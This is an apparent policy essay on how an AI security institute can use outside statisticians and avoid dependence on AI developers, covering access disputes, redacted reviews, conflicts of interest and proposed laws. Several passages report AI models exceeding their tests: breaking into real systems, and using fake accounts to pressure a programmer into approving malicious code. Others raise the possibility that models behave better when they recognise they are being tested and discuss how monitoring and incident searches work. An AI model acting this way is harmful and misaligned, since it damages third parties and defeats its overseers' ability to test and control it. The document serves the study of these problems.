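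A standing committee can also be too far from the work to find errors. In March 2026, NIST briefed its long-standing committee of outside advisers on AI, with slides on CAISI's broad aims, such as spreading AI through the US economy and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). Advisers can question priorities like these, but they can't tell from such a briefing that a confidence interval is too narrow. To find that kind of error, two or three of them need the analysis and a week to go through it.

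### Borrowing a national laboratory

France and Canada included outside experts in their institutes from the start. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security coordinates existing bodies, including the national laboratory for metrology and testing, and Inria, the national research institute for computer science. Canada's institute funds some projects through CIFAR, a research charity, and the National Research Council, the government's own laboratories, carries out others. The American centre is part of NIST, a measurement agency, which in 2024 presented the centre as building on more than 120 years of measurement science.

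An institute organised like this gets experienced measurement staff without having to recruit them, and can start work almost immediately. AISI has had a looser version of this arrangement since February 2024, through its partnership with Inria. But a laboratory has its own priorities, and may not be able to release its best statistician for four weeks when a developer brings a launch forward. The institute also needs enough staff of its own to tell the laboratory what to measure.

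NIST has tried an even broader arrangement. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) invited universities, companies and non-profits to send letters describing the expertise, data or models they could offer. NIST says its current AI consortium has six task groups on different aspects of measurement and evaluation. A consortium is a good way to find people, but members may volunteer because they have something to sell.

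### Letting outsiders supply the test

Goodson opposed having a safety institute at all, but said that if one existed, the useful thing it could do was create benchmarks and not publish them. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, also uses unpublished benchmarks but gets them from outsiders. Researchers submit an original dataset that nobody else can see, along with a task to perform on it. NIST runs the models on the task and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

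This arrangement suits a specialist who knows what a hard problem in their field looks like but cannot test ten leading models on it. The specialist has to keep the data unpublished, which is a real drawback for an academic. The developer learns how its model compares with others on questions that were not in its training data.

The programme is still tiny. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model. It hopes to reach hundreds of tests eventually but gives no dates for its four phases. The first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. At first they are for models that handle images as well as text, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported, so none would help the minister.

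Both sides take part voluntarily, and an earlier NIST programme suggests that uptake could be low. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for testing.

NIST will choose the early datasets partly by how easy they are to add. That is understandable for a new programme, but the collection will not represent any definable population of tasks, so an average score across it would be hard to interpret. NIST's *FAQs* do warn against expecting similar results on new data. NIST should also limit how often a developer can submit new versions of a model, since the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

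### Shared software and joint tests

AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, in April 2024, and added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. Later additions include tools for containing agents and reading transcripts. Anyone can use or improve them, and if a researcher builds a test in Inspect, AISI can run it the same day. AISI mostly needs to provide engineers' time to maintain the software and check contributions.

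Public code also lets statisticians check methods without asking permission. AISI's optstop, for example, keeps repeating runs where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. A reviewer would want to know how it behaves when the first ten runs all fail, because the textbook standard error would then be zero and a rule that relied on it would stop immediately.

Institutes learn from joint tests how much a result depends on who runs the test. The British, American and Singaporean institutes ran the first one in 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. The Network's members moved on to agents in July 2025, with tests covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber attacks. Testers can disagree about even more settings with agents, such as which tools to provide and when to cut off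 a run.

Suppose four institutes give the same model the same 100 questions, with ten runs each, and get scores of 58%, 60%, 61% and 65%. Chance variation between runs gives each score a standard error of about 0.9 points. But the four scores have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so differences between the institutes account for

√(2.9² − 0.9²) ≈ 2.8 points

An institute that had tested the model alone would have reported a margin of error about a third as wide as it should be. But four institutes are too few to measure the spread well. If institutes' scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the 2.9-point spread runs from 1.7 to 11 points. The Network's ten members would give a much better estimate, and if they also recorded every setting, they could trace the differences to a cause.

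Agreement can also be misleading. If all four institutes use Inspect and its grading code has a bug, they will all get the same wrong answer. At least one of them should write its own grader.

Joint work can be quick when the partners already know each other. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. About a week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. A shared assessment like this gives ministers an early answer, but institutes that pool their work can't measure how much their separate results would have differed.

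### What secrecy rules out

All these routes become harder when the test involves working attacks or intelligence about real criminals. Much of what an institute keeps secret is not classified, though. The scores of an unreleased model are mainly a commercial secret, which a confidentiality agreement can cover, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the American centre the job of leading unclassified evaluations. For the minister's test, a sensible division would be:

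| Material | Who could review it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence about real attackers | People with the right clearance |
| Working break-in tasks, answer keys and transcripts that contain usable attacks | Vetted people, on the institute's computers |
| Table of passes and failures, with codes in place of names | Uncleared statisticians under a confidentiality agreement |
| Sampling plan, estimand and analysis plan | Uncleared statisticians |
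| Analysis code and simulated data | Anyone |

A statistician without security clearance can review most of the statistics, but can't judge whether a task resembles a real break-in or whether the answer key is right. At least one outside reviewer needs clearance to judge those two things.

People who need access to the model itself create a different risk. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises a 2026 report by Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They held three workshops with 39 experts and found no common rules for granting, monitoring or withdrawing evaluators' access to closed models. Some evaluators may keep their access indefinitely after they stop needing it. The report's "Access-Risk Matrix" sets out what each level of access exposes. Even low-level access can help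 an attacker explore a system, and permission to change a model's internals could let someone corrupt it unnoticed.

RUSI wants a shared vocabulary, standard rules for access and more contact between AI safety and cybersecurity specialists. Its findings are a reason to give statisticians less access than other outsiders. This is easy to do because statisticians seldom need to use the model itself. A table of results is enough for most of their work, and the institute can give them read access that expires on a fixed date.

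### Testing without showing the questions

Sometimes a developer wants to keep its model's weights (the numbers that make it work) secret, and the institute wants to keep its test questions secret from the developer. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (NIST, March 2026) announced a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this problem. They will study how to run evaluations when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. CAISI does not appear to have published results from the agreement yet.

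OpenMined's software, PySyft, has made progress elsewhere. It coordinates a test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither the evaluator nor the developer can inspect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial by AISI and Anthropic that helped to find problems but used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. In August 2026, Singapore's institute and AVERI, another evaluator, each used confidential prompts to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

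The pilot shows that an institute can test a commercial model this way without revealing its questions. OpenMined needed nearly a decade and more than 400 contributors to get there, but later users will not have to repeat that work. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, and a government might want a neutral host before sending in working attacks. An enclave also does not improve a bad test. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) makes this point more generally.

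### A plan for one evaluation

Suppose the institute expects to compare a new model with the best open-weight model on its 730 break-in tasks. It brings in three outside statisticians. Two are academics without security clearance, and the third has clearance and has worked on weapons tests. They join while the institute is still building the tasks, when it can still add practice networks.

| When | What they receive | What they sign off |
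|---|---|---|
| Three months before the test | The types of task and the number of networks | The sampling plan |
| Week 1 | The minister's question, the estimand and the analysis code | The analysis plan |
| Weeks 2 and 3 | Cleared statistician only: 40 random tasks and a sample of graded answers | The match between tasks and plan, and the grader's error rates |
| Week 4 | The coded table of results | The estimate and its interval |
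| Week 5 | The draft note to the minister | The wording of the statistical claims |

At the first step, the academics learn that the team has put all the tasks on eight networks. If the gaps between the two models on tasks from the same network have a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error is

√[1 + (91 − 1) × 0.05] ≈ 2.3

times as large as the team assumed. The test was supposed to detect a gap of five points with 80% power, but it could reliably detect only one of about 12. With 20 networks, that falls to about eight. The minister has said that a ten-point gap would justify approaching the developer, so the statisticians ask for 20 networks and sign the plan once the team agrees.

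In week 1, the academics test the analysis code on simulated data. They generate 1,000 sets of results in which the true gap is ten points, and count how often the code's 95% interval contains that gap. The count should be close to 950. If the code ignored the networks, the count would be only about 760 with 20 networks and about 600 with the original eight. They can find this mistake without seeing a break-in task.

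The cleared statistician then works through 40 randomly chosen tasks with a security expert. If they find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of the tasks are faulty. If they find even one fault, they should check more tasks before anyone calculates a score. The statistician also compares the automated grader's marks with people's marks on the same answers.

In week 4, the academics run their own analysis of the coded table without using the institute's code. If they get a different answer, the two teams have to find out why before they pass the result on. All this might take 15 days of the academics' time, which would cost £10,500 at £700 a day.

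The outside statisticians' signatures cover only the statistics, not whether the model is safe. The institute remains responsible for the result. If a statistician refuses to sign and the minister can't wait, the institute should send the result with the objection attached in the statistician's own words.

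## Dependence on the major AI developers

The plan for the three outside statisticians depends on the developer letting the institute test its model, which AISI has no legal power to require. Developers can also decide what to reveal about a model and which version to submit, hire an institute's staff, supply it with computing power, and negotiate over what it may publish. Each of these gives a company a chance to influence how an institute tests, and in a few cases there is evidence of such influence.

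### Access to models

To answer the minister's question, the testers need the model before its release and with its safeguards off, and only the developer can provide that. After the release they could pay for an ordinary account, but they would then be testing the model and its safeguards together. If the model can complete 65% of the break-in tasks and its safeguards block 80% of all requests, the testers would measure

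0.20 × 65% = 13%

and the score alone would not tell them whether the model was weak or well guarded.

CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, lists AISI's access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but does not give their terms. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based on published research and interviews with 16 experts, warned that this kind of testing was voluntary and at the companies' discretion. It found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access, but AISI's existing relationships were not enough in September 2026 either.

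### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, without submitting it to AISI. Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic offered the model only to approved American organisations, so AISI could not buy an account. AISI did test OpenAI's new Astra model that week.

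On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), and a British official confirmed the story the next day. The aim, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners.

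Anthropic appeared to be complying, and neither company commented. Two days before the story broke, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) linked the request to these launches, though it is unclear whether AISI had seen any of the three models beforehand.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its position. The change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British Minister for AI, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). It allowed developers to give AISI early access again without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

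Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap in access was at least 40 days, because Anthropic had held that model back since its launch.

It is hard to tell how much of this the companies chose. A senior American official told Politico that early US review had been the policy "with every new frontier model", but AISI had tested Astra only three weeks earlier. Perhaps the US government had finished reviewing Astra first, or perhaps the policy was looser than the official suggested. Butcher calls the instruction an order, while most other accounts call it a request. A request has no legal force, but Anthropic had good reason to take this one seriously. In June, Washington had temporarily restricted exports of two of Anthropic's earlier models, as Kelly noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos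 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

So the US government, acting through the companies, probably caused the best-documented case of AISI losing access. A British institute that tests American models depends on the US government as well as on the developers, and AISI's good relations with the developers did not protect it. Nothing suggests that anyone in this dispute wanted to change AISI's methods or suppress a finding.

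Lost access still distorts the results, because the models an institute misses are not a random sample. Suppose developers release ten models in a year. Seven of them complete 40% of the break-in tasks and three complete 70%, so the average is 49%. If AISI can't test the three strongest, its published average will be 40%, however carefully it analyses the other seven. Mythos 5.1 was a specialist cyber model, which is the most important kind to include in a hacking evaluation. An institute should therefore list the important models it did not test next to the ones it did.

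If AISI lost access to the major developers' models for longer, it could still test open-weight models without anyone's permission. But because open models are four to seven months behind, it would learn about many dangers only when anyone could already download the models that pose them.

### Information about models

An institute that has the model still depends on the developer for much of the information it needs to interpret a score, such as how the developer trained the model, how its staff use it and what went wrong in earlier tests. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from METR, the independent evaluation group. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was unlikely. It published a redacted version of the report in August and gave METR the internal version.

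On 20 October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of some examples it had left out of the public version.

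This is a kind of documented influence. People who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if Anthropic had good security reasons for removing the examples. The reviewers, who called their review "relatively lightweight", relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so they could not check what the company had also left out of the internal version.

The developer may also be unaware of some incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, and that staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR.

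Anthropic then ran a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Simple software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An outside evaluator could not realistically have replaced it with random sampling. If the evaluator read 3,000 of the unflagged transcripts and found nothing, up to 0.1% of them, or about 470,000, could still contain missed incidents. An institute has to rely on the developer's search for such rare events, so it should test that search, for example by planting known incidents and counting how many the software finds.

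### Choosing what to test

A developer can also influence a result by choosing which model to submit and when. At the Royal Statistical Society's 2023 debate, Andrew Garrett asked how an institute would know which systems existed. Martin Goodson, the speaker who opposed having an institute, replied, according to Tarran, that it would not know unless companies volunteered. AISI has since built up regular contact with the leading developers, but it still can't ask to test a model it doesn't know about.

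The Ada Lovelace Institute found that companies could pick the evaluations that suited them, and that existing tests seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the public interest. It also pointed out that small changes to a system can alter its behaviour unpredictably. If a developer adjusts its model after AISI's test, the result may not apply to the version people use. AISI should record exactly which version it tested and repeat a sample of the tasks on the released version.

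Even honest complaints from a developer can bias a result. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly at a danger threshold, so it has a 50% chance of scoring above the threshold on any one test. If it scores above, the developer points out a real fault in the test and the institute repeats it. If it scores below, nobody looks for faults. The institute will flag the model only if it scores too high twice, which happens 25% of the time. I know of no public case of this at AISI. The remedy is to have the developer report all suspected faults before it sees the score.

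### Staff and advisers

AISI hired some of its early technical staff from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, and CEPA thinks this helped it win the companies' trust. These hires also know how developers get the best performance out of a model, which an institute badly needs. But they may share their former employers' assumptions about which dangers are serious, and some will hope to go back, which gives them a reason to keep those companies happy. There is no public evidence that either problem has changed an AISI result.

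At the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Mihaela van der Schaar raised a similar concern about academics. She said many "have two hats" because they are professors who also work for big technology companies "for a lot of money". Putting them in a safety institute would create "potential for corruption", she said, although she was not predicting that it would happen. She wanted a very big separation between the people who develop AI and the people who test it. An institute would lose a lot of expertise if it excluded everyone with industry experience, but much less if it excluded only those whom a developer currently pays. The part-time academics who help AISI should at least have to choose between working for it and working for a developer.

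The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) concerns a more prominent case. In this letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science and technology committee, questioned Narayan about Matt Clifford. Clifford had advised the Prime Minister on AI and chaired ARIA, the agency that funds ambitious British research. He had taken what Onwurah called a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post.

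Onwurah described this as a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, how it would stop valuable information from ARIA reaching the company, and whether some conflicts were too serious for Clifford to manage by recusing himself from particular decisions. She requested a reply by 18 September.

The letter documents a conflict of interest, which is an opportunity for influence. It does not accuse Clifford of passing on information or influencing any decision, and ARIA does not test models for AISI. Still, someone who has advised a Prime Minister on AI knows how ministers weigh warnings from the testers, and that knowledge is useful to a company that expects some of those warnings to be about its own models.

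### Money and equipment

Taxpayers fund AISI, and in May The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million. Developers therefore can't threaten to cut AISI's budget, which makes AISI more independent than an evaluator paid by the companies it tests.

It is harder to keep an institute's equipment separate from the developers'. Van der Schaar warned that proper testing might need more computing power than most governments or universities have. A developer can offer free use of its models and computers, and an institute short of money may drop the tests that the developer won't support. For a test that needs 7,300 runs at £20 each, free use would be worth £146,000. If the developer covered only half the runs, the institute would have to find the other £73,000 or accept wider margins of error.

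The British government is now accepting company resources on a much larger scale, for a different body. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), an announcement of 24 October, confirms up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside £100 million from the government:

| Contributor | Amount | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
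| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models and technical support |

The companies could thus supply two-thirds of the laboratory's declared resources. None of their share is a cash grant, as EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) points out. Companies set the price of their own credits, so providing £100 million of credits may cost a developer much less than £100 million. Credits also tie the laboratory to the company that issued them, because researchers will build their software around that company's models and find it expensive to switch.

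The laboratory will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. It will work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, and access to the best models is useful for that work. Its stated mission does not include judging whether those models are safe, so the arrangement is much less worrying than company funding for AISI would be.

However, the Cabinet Office sponsors both bodies. It announced the laboratory and is AISI's parent department. If AISI finds a serious biological danger in an OpenAI model, officials who want to publish the finding will be in the same department as officials who need OpenAI's credits. This only creates an opportunity for influence, which the government could reduce by having the contracts state that the companies can't withdraw support because of anything AISI publishes.

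### Control over publication

An institute with full access and sound methods can still mislead the public if the developer decides what it may publish. METR's work with Anthropic shows how much the terms matter, because they changed during the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's 20 October review or redact any part of it, but apparently did neither. After the company's comments, METR made small changes to the wording and improved a piece of methodology without changing its conclusions. The veto could still have affected how the reviewers wrote, since people who know that a company can block their report may soften it in advance without being asked.

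METR had agreed to that review before new terms took effect. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), however, Anthropic could require them to remove certain sensitive details.

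The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

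This is the clearest documented case of a developer controlling what an evaluator publishes. It also shows good practice, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

But readers can't redo the analysis. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so a different team might have reached another conclusion. In METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders would need to see the evidence to judge how close the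 models were to that threshold.

METR is a private non-profit, so none of this shows what terms AISI has accepted. The British government could settle the question by publishing the parts of its agreements that cover delays, redactions and vetoes.

### Should the companies pay?

Goodson had a different complaint about AISI in 2023. He said taxpayers would be doing product development for large American companies. He argued that AI companies should pay to show that their products are safe, as drug companies do by spending billions on trials.

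This is a fair argument about money, but it doesn't mean that the companies should also choose the testers. Drug companies usually run their own trials, but a regulator can demand the results and refuse to approve the drug. AISI has no power to refuse approval. If developers hired AI testers directly, the testers would know that they might lose the next contract if they wrote a harsh report.

A compulsory levy would avoid this. If Parliament charged five developers equally for AISI's yearly budget of £66 million, each would pay £13.2 million, whatever AISI found. The Treasury could collect the money and pass it on, so no company could withhold it after a bad result.

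Goodson also argued that making companies prove safety would require a licensing system like the one for drugs, which he thought impossible when teenagers can build AI systems in their bedrooms. I think that overstates the difficulty. A government could limit licensing to models above some threshold of ability or computing power, which few teenagers could afford to train. But it would have to revise the threshold regularly as training gets cheaper.

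### In defence of cooperation

Supporters of voluntary testing say that developers know their models best, and this is mostly true. A developer's staff have spent months learning which prompts and tools bring out a model's abilities, and without their help AISI could easily report that a dangerous model is weak. Anthropic says it is giving evaluators deep access to close the gap between their understanding and its own. But the transcripts that Anthropic missed show that a developer also needs an outsider to make it look in some of the places it has overlooked.

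Another defence is that early access requires goodwill. A company forced to cooperate could send the model a day before release and answer questions slowly, while a willing partner might offer four weeks of access and an engineer to help. CEPA credits AISI's success partly to the trust it has built. A Google-funded policy fellow wrote the CEPA article, which deserves some weight because Google DeepMind is one of the developers AISI tests. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. An adversarial inspector might also have found the weaknesses, but perhaps too late for OpenAI to fix them before release.

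The best evidence that AISI has kept its independence is that it publishes findings that are unwelcome to developers. Its evaluation of Mythos, published within six days of the model's announcement, is a weaker example than it seems because it did not contradict Anthropic. AISI warned that the model was very good at hacking, but Anthropic had already called it too dangerous for general release.

AISI's report of 4 August 2026 is more convincing. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. That is 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts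 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real programmer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the incident in October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. An institute controlled by a developer would probably not have disagreed with it in public. The report was also embarrassing for AISI, which had deliberately allowed the internet access.

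But published findings can't show what an institute decided not to publish. If AISI announced every major evaluation at the start, outsiders could count how many never led to a report.

Critics of METR would say that openness is not enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit. AISI has public money and more staff, but the objection about revocable authority applies to it almost as strongly.

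### Safeguards

Each of the usual safeguards protects against a particular kind of influence, so an institute can't pick one or two and consider itself independent.

| Safeguard | Channel it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Access to models, and information about them if the law covers documents and logs | A foreign government can forbid the developer to comply |
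| Register of interests | Hidden conflicts among staff and advisers | People keep the interests they declare |
| Cooling-off period | The promise of a job with a developer | Friendships and old loyalties |
| Plan fixed before access | Pressure to drop or change tests | The developer may submit an unusually safe version |
| Publication rights | Vetoes and unexplained delays | Some details are too dangerous to publish |
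| Private tests | A developer's chance to prepare for the questions | The developer may record them during the test |
| Independent re-analysis | Biased analysis by staff, and selective reporting | Faults in the original data |

A legal right of access would help most, but it should guarantee a minimum testing period, a version of the model with the safeguards off, and the developer's own records of relevant incidents. Without these, a company could obey the law and still make a good test impossible. Access also achieves little unless the evaluators are skilled. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made this point about METR's move into Anthropic, stressing evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

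A register of interests would cost little, and AISI could publish one for its senior staff and outside advisers within weeks. It should cover shares, paid work, research funding and recent employment. Anthropic says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and a government institute should not have a weaker rule. If AISI cannot name a tester for secrecy reasons, someone outside the team can check that tester's entry.

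Cooling-off periods cost more. If AISI paid ten departing testers a year to wait six months before joining a developer, at its top salary of £145,000, it would spend £725,000, or about 1% of its budget. The larger problem might be recruitment, because some good engineers would refuse a job with this restriction. A sensible rule would cover only people who had recently tested the models of the developer they were joining, and would first require AISI to move them to other work as soon as they started negotiating for a job there.

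The institute can fix its plan in advance even when the plan has to stay secret. It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the plan and changes if anyone edits a word. A reviewer who later sees the plan can recompute the code and confirm that nobody dropped a test after seeing the results.

Before publishing a result, the institute could give the developer ten working days to identify errors and dangerous details, then make the final decision on publication itself. At a minimum, it could follow METR's practice of describing what is missing from a report. The same rule should apply to ministers, since a government that wants a company's investment may be as keen as the company to delay a bad result.

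Private tests lose some of their value once they have run on a developer's computers. To check for this, an institute could split its 730 break-in tasks at random and hold back half until the developer's next model. If that model completes 70% of the previously used tasks and 60% of the held-back ones, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

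Independent re-analysis works best when the second team has no stake in the answer. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic had a stake in its model's reputation, and AISI in how people judged its test. Another member of the Network could have analysed the same 43 transcripts.

None of the seven safeguards addresses financial dependence on the developers. To avoid it, an institute needs its own computing budget and a rule that it pays the normal price for whatever it uses. If Parliament wants the developers to bear the cost, it could charge them a levy. AISI could already afford the computing for most of its tests.

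### Proposed laws in Britain and the United States

Onwurah also asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, or whether the government was considering legal requirements. Butcher reports that Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for operators of critical infrastructure. Neither the bill nor the amendments would give AISI a right of access to unreleased models, but reports of real attacks could help it check whether its practice networks resemble real ones.

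Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a far stricter law. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, would ban anyone in Britain from building superintelligent AI. Ministers would also have to keep track of systems that might lead to it, and limit them. Keeping track of such systems would presumably require some right to inspect models. But private members' bills like this one rarely pass without government support, and a ban in Britain would have little direct effect on developers who train their models in the United States.

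American policy has so far relied mostly on companies' promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but they remain free to choose which ones. President Trump's AI task force went a little further on 9 October, when it said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress to regulate advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. They are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI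 Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

Any of these could end American testers' dependence on developers' goodwill. They would probably do less for AISI and might make its position harder, since a US regulator with the power to approve releases would have a stronger reason to insist on seeing every model first. A British law alone could not solve this, because a company can't obey a British demand for a model that the US government has forbidden it to export. AISI therefore also needs a written agreement between the two governments that lets it test new models at the same time as its American counterpart, with a deadline for resolving any objection.
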